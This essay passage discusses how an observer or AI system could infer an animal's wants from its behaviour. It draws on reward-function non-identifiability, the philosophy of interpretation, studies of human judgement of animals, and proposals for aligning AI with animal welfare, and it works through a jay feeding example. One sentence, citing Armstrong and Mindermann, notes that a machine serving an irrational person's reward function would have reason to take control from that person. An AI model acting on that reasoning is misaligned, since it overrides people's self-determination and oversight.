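The argument is weaker for animals less closely related to us. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 320 million years ago. A jay has dopamine cells and a striatum, so part of the argument still applies, but the upper part of its brain is organised quite differently from ours, and it has no lips, so we can't use lip-licking as a sign of liking. Day-old chicks shake their heads and wipe their beaks after pecking at something bitter, which might serve as a sign of dislike. Fish separated from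 our line more than 400 million years ago, and biologists disagree about which of their brain regions correspond to ours. Berridge quotes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who thinks that subjective feeling probably arose in the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago. If so, fish could have inherited it from the same ancestors as we did.

Octopuses did not inherit the vertebrate brain, because their ancestors split from ours before it evolved. More than half of an octopus's nerve cells are in its arms, so there may be no central place where researchers could measure how much it values a crab. Insects are about as distantly related to us. They also use dopamine, but in fruit flies some dopamine cells respond to sugar and others to electric shocks, so a researcher who assumed that dopamine always signals reward would misinterpret the cells that respond to shocks.

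For a fly, then, the researcher would have to establish a bridging assumption from scratch, using something flies almost certainly want. A hungry fly extends its mouthparts when sugar touches its feet. This looks a little like a rat licking its lips, but it is also how a fly starts to eat, so it could be a sign of wanting or liking, or a reflex that involves neither.

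## Human judgement and decisions made for animals

Most people who saw a hungry fly stretch its mouthparts towards sugar would say that it wanted the sugar. People make similar judgements about one another all day, and they often agree about who is angry or who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so they conclude that people must share normative assumptions about one another to reach this agreement. It is much less clear that these assumptions work for flies or jays.

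Armstrong is optimistic about the human case. The post *Figuring out what Alice wants non human Alice* returns to the poker player who calls either because she wants money or because she wants to flatter Bob. We could soon find out which by watching what she tells her friends, or what she does after glimpsing Bob's cards, but only because we assume she is an ordinary human. Another possible agent wants to flatter Bob yet acts in every situation as if it wanted money. Armstrong rejects this possibility only because such an agent isn't "human" by our models of humans. He therefore proposes to extract the assumptions people already make about each other and build them into the method of inference.

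A jay isn't human either, so we can't reject an account of a jay because it would be a strange account of a person. One commenter on the post also objected that people's assumptions contain errors, and that correcting them requires knowing how people go wrong, which is as hard as the original problem. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier, but thought it could be solved, and argued that the way people model one another is part of the definition of human values. Even if that is right about people, what a jay wants seems unlikely to depend on how people model jays.

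### Charity and the intentional stance

The philosopher Donald Davidson worked on a problem with the same structure. What people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, and a listener observes neither. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two kinds of boat differ in where the rear mast stands.) The companion may have misjudged the position of the mast, or may use "yawl" for what we call a ketch. Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, under which we interpret people so that most of their beliefs are true and most of their actions reasonable by our own standards. He thought we could not begin to interpret anyone without it.

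The principle of charity rules out the explanation that a jay hates worms but skilfully pursues them, because nothing could be less reasonable. It helps less when a jay takes bread now instead of waiting four steps for a worm it likes better. The bird may have chosen well because it discounts the future or dislikes waiting, or it may have made a mistake because it has short foresight. A charitable observer will favour the explanations in which the bird chose well, and so will tend to underestimate how often animals act against their own wants.

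Davidson did not extend charity to animals. "Rational Animals" (1982) discusses a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has gone up a maple. It seems natural to say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson thought there was no good answer to whether a creature without language also believes that the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, or in the same tree as last time, and argued that only creatures with language have beliefs at all. This seems too strong, because experiments can show roughly how an animal classifies things. If a jay waits just as long for a rubber worm it has never tasted as for a real one, then "a thing that looks like a worm" describes what it expects better than "a mealworm" does. The description is vague, but it is good enough to predict what the jay will wait for.

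Daniel Dennett was far more willing to interpret animals. His *intentional stance* treats a creature as a rational agent. The observer works out what the creature ought to believe, given its senses and situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs, then predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett says that if these predictions are reliably good, the creature really has beliefs and desires, and that in a minimal sense this applies even to a thermostat.

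In a 1983 article, Dennett applied the intentional stance to vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When one vervet gives the leopard call, the others run up trees. The caller may just make that noise when frightened, or it may want the others to climb, or it may want them to believe that a leopard is near. Dennett advised researchers to take the richer interpretations seriously and use them to design tests. For example, vervets travelling alone reportedly climb a tree in silence when they see a leopard, which is evidence that the call isn't just a cry of fright. Their silence doesn't show whether a caller wants to change what the others believe or only what they do.

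Someone using the stance fills in an animal's reward function by asking what it ought to want, given its biological needs. This assumes that evolution made animals near-optimal, which Dennett defended in the same article. The assumption is enough to rule out that a jay hates food, but not to tell whether a jay that takes the bread has short foresight or dislikes waiting, since both birds want food and behave the same way. Dennett accepted that when two interpretations predict equally well, there may be no further fact about which is true. But a keeper deciding whether to make the bird wait still has to choose between them, because they imply opposite actions.

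### How well people read animals

Many dog owners say that their dog looks guilty when it has misbehaved. Alexandra Horowitz tested this in 2009 with 14 dogs, whose owners told them not to eat a treat and then left the room. When the owners returned, Horowitz sometimes misled them about whether the dog had obeyed. The dogs looked guilty in response to their owners' scolding, whether or not they had eaten the treat, and obedient dogs that were scolded looked guiltiest.

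People also judge an animal's feelings by its surroundings. In a study published in 2025, Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne edited films of a dog so that the same footage seemed to show it reacting to different things. Viewers thought the dog felt good when it seemed to be looking at its lead and bad when it seemed to be looking at a vacuum cleaner. They were mostly reporting what they expected a dog to feel in that situation. Using context this way is often sensible, since most dogs like walks, but the judgements would be least reliable for an unusual dog.

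Experience helps with some judgements. Michele Wan and colleagues showed films of dogs to more than 2,000 people in 2012, and found that almost everyone could recognise a happy dog, while people who worked with dogs were better at recognising a frightened one. But the researchers took the correct answers from a panel of experts, so the study measured how well people agreed with experts. If the experts consistently misread dogs, people who made the same mistakes would have scored highest.

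Observers can agree well even without training. Françoise Wemelsfelder and colleagues asked people to watch pigs and describe their manner in whatever words they liked, such as "confident" or "nervous", and found that the observers' ratings matched closely. But observers can also share a bias. Frank Tuyttens and colleagues showed students the same film of laying hens twice, and the students rated the birds more favourably when told they came from an organic farm.

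A better test uses situations in which there is little doubt about how the animal feels. In 2022, Elodie Briefer's group played people the calls of pigs, horses, goats and other hoofed animals, recorded in situations such as waiting for food or being separated from companions. The test still assumes, for example, that separation feels bad to a goat. Listeners correctly judged whether the feeling was good or bad about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Those who worked with animals did better.

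These studies ask people to recognise strong, simple feelings in familiar mammals. Someone inferring a reward function must also judge how much a hen would give up for a dust bath, or whether a jay that quits early is impatient or lacks foresight. People's success at recognising a happy dog is weak evidence of how well they can make those judgements.

### Anthropomorphism and its opposite

Researchers have long worried about *anthropomorphism*, the mistake of attributing to animals human thoughts and feelings they don't have. In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. The primatologist Frans de Waal later named the opposite mistake *anthropodenial*, refusing to see human-like traits that animals do have.

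Morgan's rule is a less safe default than it sounds, because someone who always preferred the explanation that assumes the least would conclude that the jay wants nothing and simply does what it does. The rule can still be useful when the explanation based on a lower process makes different predictions that researchers can test, as with the vervet's cry of fright. When the predictions are identical, following the rule only expresses a preference for crediting the animal with too little rather than too much.

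People can harm an animal by reading too much or too little into its behaviour. An owner who thinks that a dog feels guilty may punish it for an offence it has forgotten, and a farmer who thinks that hens don't mind confinement may keep them in small cages all their lives. Reading too little into behaviour probably does more harm at present, because people have a motive for doing so. In 2012, Brock Bastian and colleagues found that meat-eaters credited sheep and cows with less of a mind after being reminded that the animals would be killed for food. An essay in the newsletter of Anima International, an animal advocacy organisation, compares people who give animals almost no moral weight with intelligent people in the past who concluded that babies did not feel pain. Doctors described their doubts about babies' pain as scientific caution, but those doubts led them to operate with little or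 no anaesthetic.

This argument supports giving animals the benefit of the doubt when the burden of doing so is small. It doesn't support accepting every rich interpretation of their behaviour, because someone who gives hens the benefit of the doubt still has to know whether they would rather have more space or a dust bath.

### What designers of AI systems would have to assume

Writers who want future AI systems to take animals' wants into account differ over how much to rely on human judgement. Ziesche (2021), in *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, would rely on it very little, arguing that people are biased because they want animals' meat, eggs, fur and habitats. Ziesche's main proposal is therefore to give AI systems raw data from microchips, camera traps, satellites and physiological measurements, without the conclusions people have drawn from them. Ziesche names inverse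 reinforcement learning as one way to analyse the data.

Ziesche is right about the bias, but removing people's conclusions also removes the assumptions that make the data informative about wants. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, a system with only a complete record of what cows do could not rule out any reward function. Physiological data would help only if someone had decided what a rise in stress hormones means. If a programmer chose noisy rationality as the planner, the system would still rely on a human assumption, one less visible than a farmer's opinion.

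Ziesche openly makes one assumption about what animals want, which is that every species prefers self-preservation. This is plausible for most animals most of the time, but a worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Ziesche also uses the assumption to argue for protecting endangered species first, but an individual tiger may want to stay alive without wanting there to be more tigers.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers can't leave such choices to the machine, because they must decide at the start whose values count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. Ziesche quotes Baum's warning that designers don't know what it is like to be a cow or a frog, and so "must make sweeping assumptions" to infer the animal's values from any measurement. The theorem gives a precise reason for this warning, since designers can't tell from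 behaviour which planner to assume.

Combining the values of different animals is also difficult because their reward functions have no common unit. Research by Rethink Priorities, cited in Anima International's essay, tried to compare how much different species can suffer or enjoy. The 90 per cent range for a pig runs from 0.005 to 1.031 times a human's capacity. Even a designer who had perfectly recovered the reward functions of a pig and a person would face that uncertainty when the two wanted conflicting things.

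*Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (Moret, 2023) proposes extending *coherent extrapolated volition* to every sentient being. This is the idea that a very powerful AI should do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and had longer to think. The AI would build a detailed model of each animal's mind, improve the model's knowledge and reasoning without altering the animal itself, and follow the wants that the improved models had in common.

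A detailed model of a jay's mind contains much more information than its behaviour does, and could rule out explanations of that behaviour that match nothing in its brain. But to improve the model's reasoning without changing its wants, the AI must first distinguish the two. If the jay takes the bread because it has short foresight, a model with better foresight will wait for the worm, but if the jay dislikes waiting, the model will still take the bread. If the jay discounts the future, the designers must decide whether to correct its impatience or respect it as a preference. Moret admits that we have no idea what a squirrel's extrapolated wants would look like, but argues that this uncertainty is no reason to leave squirrels out.

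Moret also assumes that all sentient beings want good experiences and want to avoid bad ones. This would exclude many sign-reversed accounts if we could tell which experiences are good for a squirrel. To do that, we would have to find a signal in its brain or body and decide whether an increase or a decrease in it is good, so we would still face the problem of choosing the sign.

Other proposals require less inference about what animals want. *AI Alignment* argues for preventing harm to animals when this doesn't require a significant sacrifice, which means knowing some of the things that harm them but not their whole reward function. The Anima International essay suggests training AI systems on many practical cases that people can agree on, such as that a program buying food for a company should choose higher-welfare eggs even if they cost somewhat more. This approach openly replaces inference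 from behaviour with human judgement. It should work best for cases like those in the training set. According to the essay, nobody knows whether it would extend to harder ones, such as whether to stop predation in the wild.

### Whether to aim at the reward function

Inferring an animal's wants or reward function may be the wrong aim. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that a reward function can represent a person's preferences, and that preferences adequately represent what people value. It argues that people construct their preferences and hold values that they can't measure on one scale. Animals also seem to construct their wants, at least in part. Farmed mink work hard to reach a pool once they have used one, but it isn't clear that mink without that experience miss it. A single reward function for mink would obscure the question of whether to give them that experience.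 The rats that pursue a reward without enjoying it more also give us reason to doubt that satisfying a want is always good for the animal.

People could also satisfy animals' reward functions in a way that few would regard as an improvement in how we treat animals. Anima International's essay describes a future in which producers engineer animals to enjoy life inside factory farms. Some people would welcome that as an end to suffering and others would think it wronged the animals, even if both groups agreed about the new animals' reward function.

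The alternative to inferring what an animal wants from its behaviour is to judge its welfare directly. Many animal welfare scientists work from lists of things that can go wrong, such as the five domains that Ziesche cites. These cover hunger and thirst, the physical environment, disease and injury, restrictions on behaviour, and states such as fear and pain. Someone who finds that a hen has a broken bone can conclude that something is wrong without a theory of how hens plan. This kind of evidence can also show that an animal's choice is bad for it, as when a dog eagerly eats chocolate.

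A list doesn't specify how to trade one item against another, though. Suppose that hens with access to a field have more parasites but can forage, while hens in a barn are healthier but bored. A scientist who ranks the barn higher has decided that health matters more to hens than foraging does. A reward function would specify how much each matters to the hens, but without some evidence from their choices, people will choose the weights, and they often have a stake in the answer. Marian Dawkins, who gave hens the choice between a cage and a run, has proposed asking of any animal whether it is healthy and whether it has what it wants.

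The two kinds of evidence sometimes support each other. In 2000, T. C. Danbury and colleagues offered meat chickens two differently coloured feeds, one of which contained a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy ones did, and its share of their diet rose with the severity of their lameness. The lameness suggested that the birds were in pain but didn't show that they minded it, and their choice of feed might have reflected a taste for the drug. It is much harder to explain both the lameness and the choice without supposing that lame chickens want relief from something unpleasant. So for decisions about welfare, it is better to treat an animal's reward function as evidence than as the target, though no other evidence fully replaces it.

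### Choosing while several rewards still fit

A keeper often has to act before anyone knows which explanation of an animal's behaviour is right. It is safer to keep every reward function that fits the behaviour, and look for an action that does reasonably well under all of them, than to treat the most plausible one as true. A keeper who relies on a single reward function will be confident in an action even when a different one would be better under the others.

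The jay ate bread worth 1 instead of waiting four steps for a large worm worth 3. Its keeper still can't tell whether it discounts the future by a factor of 0.7 per step, can't look more than three steps ahead, or loses 0.75 for each step of waiting. The keeper can provide only one food: the bread, the large worm, or a smaller worm worth 2.6 that arrives after two steps. The table gives the value of each food to the jay under each explanation, counting the discount factor as part of what the jay wants.

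| Food provided | Discounts the future | Short foresight | Dislikes waiting | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Large worm after 4 steps | 0.72 | 3 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Small worm after 2 steps | 1.27 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The small worm is better than the bread in every column, so the keeper can reject the bread without knowing which explanation is true. The large worm is harder to reject, because it is the best choice for a bird with short foresight. *Minimax regret* is a rule for such cases. For each food, the keeper works out how much the jay would lose, under each explanation, compared with the best food for it, and then picks the food whose largest loss is smallest. The large worm could lose the jay 1.1, if it dislikes waiting. The small worm could lose it at most 0.4, if it has short foresight, so the rule favours the small worm. (If the keeper feeds the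 jay many times, providing the large worm on about 27 per cent of occasions reduces the largest average loss to 0.29.)

Letting the jay choose between the bread and the large worm would not avoid the problem, because it would take the bread under all three explanations, and the bread has the largest possible regret in the table. Overruling the jay also carries a risk. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine serving an irrational person's reward function would have reason to take control away from that person, and that their mathematics doesn't capture the value of self-determination. If being able to choose matters to a jay, the table doesn't account for it.

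The rule also needs a common scale across explanations. The table assumes that bread is worth the same to the jay under each one, but the jay's choices can't establish that. If all the numbers in the short-foresight column were three times as large, the jay could lose 1.2 by getting the small worm, and the rule would favour the large worm.

So far, the keeper has considered only jays that like food. Suppose the keeper adds the sign-reversed jay, which behaves exactly like the one with short foresight. To the sign-reversed jay, the bread is worth −1, the small worm −2.6 and the large worm −3. The small worm is therefore no longer better than the bread in every column. The largest possible loss is now 1.6 from the small worm and 2 from either the bread or the large worm. The keeper can reduce the largest expected loss to 1 by tossing a coin between the bread and the large worm, and no other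 method does better. This is half the largest possible loss, as in the earlier two-aviary example.

Even after studying the jay carefully, a keeper who follows the rule would therefore toss a coin between the food the bird took and the food it passed up. Leaving out the reversed jay makes the rule useful again, but the bird's behaviour doesn't justify this, so the keeper has to assume that jays generally pursue what they want. A keeper who uses probabilities instead can give the reversed jay such a low probability that it hardly affects the decision, but this relies on the same assumption.

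### Predictions that survive

Sometimes all the reward functions that fit the behaviour lead to the same prediction, and then it doesn't matter which is true. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, the economists Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) work out when this happens for predictions about a changed environment. They assume that the agent plans optimally and that the researcher knows its discount factor and the form of the noise in its choices.

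Removing one of the options is a safe case. Suppose a noisily rational jay takes bread on 50 per cent of occasions, a worm on 30 per cent and cheese on 20 per cent. If the keeper stops offering bread, every reward function that fits predicts that the jay will take the worm 60 per cent of the time and cheese 40 per cent. The same holds when choices affect the future, because the remaining actions lead where they did before, so two reward functions that differ only by shaping still produce the same behaviour. (If removing an option also puts some states out of reach, further conditions apply.)

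Predictions also hold when the reward for an action changes by a known amount. Economists can use this result when a government pays people a fixed subsidy. It is less useful with animals, because a keeper who gives a jay five more grams of seed doesn't know how much that adds to the jay's reward.

Predictions are generally no longer unique when actions begin to lead to different results, as happens when a farmer moves hens to a new kind of housing. The prediction may still be unique if the researcher assumes that the hens' rewards depend on only a few features, such as space and litter, but it will be right only if that assumption is true.

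A model can also be reliable for one question and not for another. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared two models of how American landowners decide whether to plant crops. One set some of the costs of changing land use to zero, while the other estimated them using land prices. Both predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in what crops earn. But they predicted effects in opposite directions if replanting became more expensive, as it might under a fertiliser tax.

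Knowing what an animal will do isn't always enough to know whether it is better off. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that a change's effect on welfare can remain unknown even when every reward function predicts the same behaviour. For example, suppose a keeper plays a radio in the aviary all day. If the noise is equally pleasant or unpleasant wherever the jay goes and whatever it does, the jay's choices will stay the same, and the keeper can't tell from them whether it likes the radio.

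*Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) describes how to start from the prediction a researcher needs and choose which quantities to fix by assumption, so that small errors in them affect that prediction as little as possible. A keeper can work in a similar way. The keeper can reject the bread in favour of the small worm without knowing why the jay was impatient. The choice between the small worm and the large one depends on whether the bird minds waiting, so the next experiment should remove the bread and offer the same worm after one step or after three. With a delay longer than three steps, a bird with short foresight would also choose the sooner worm, so neither delay should exceed that limit.
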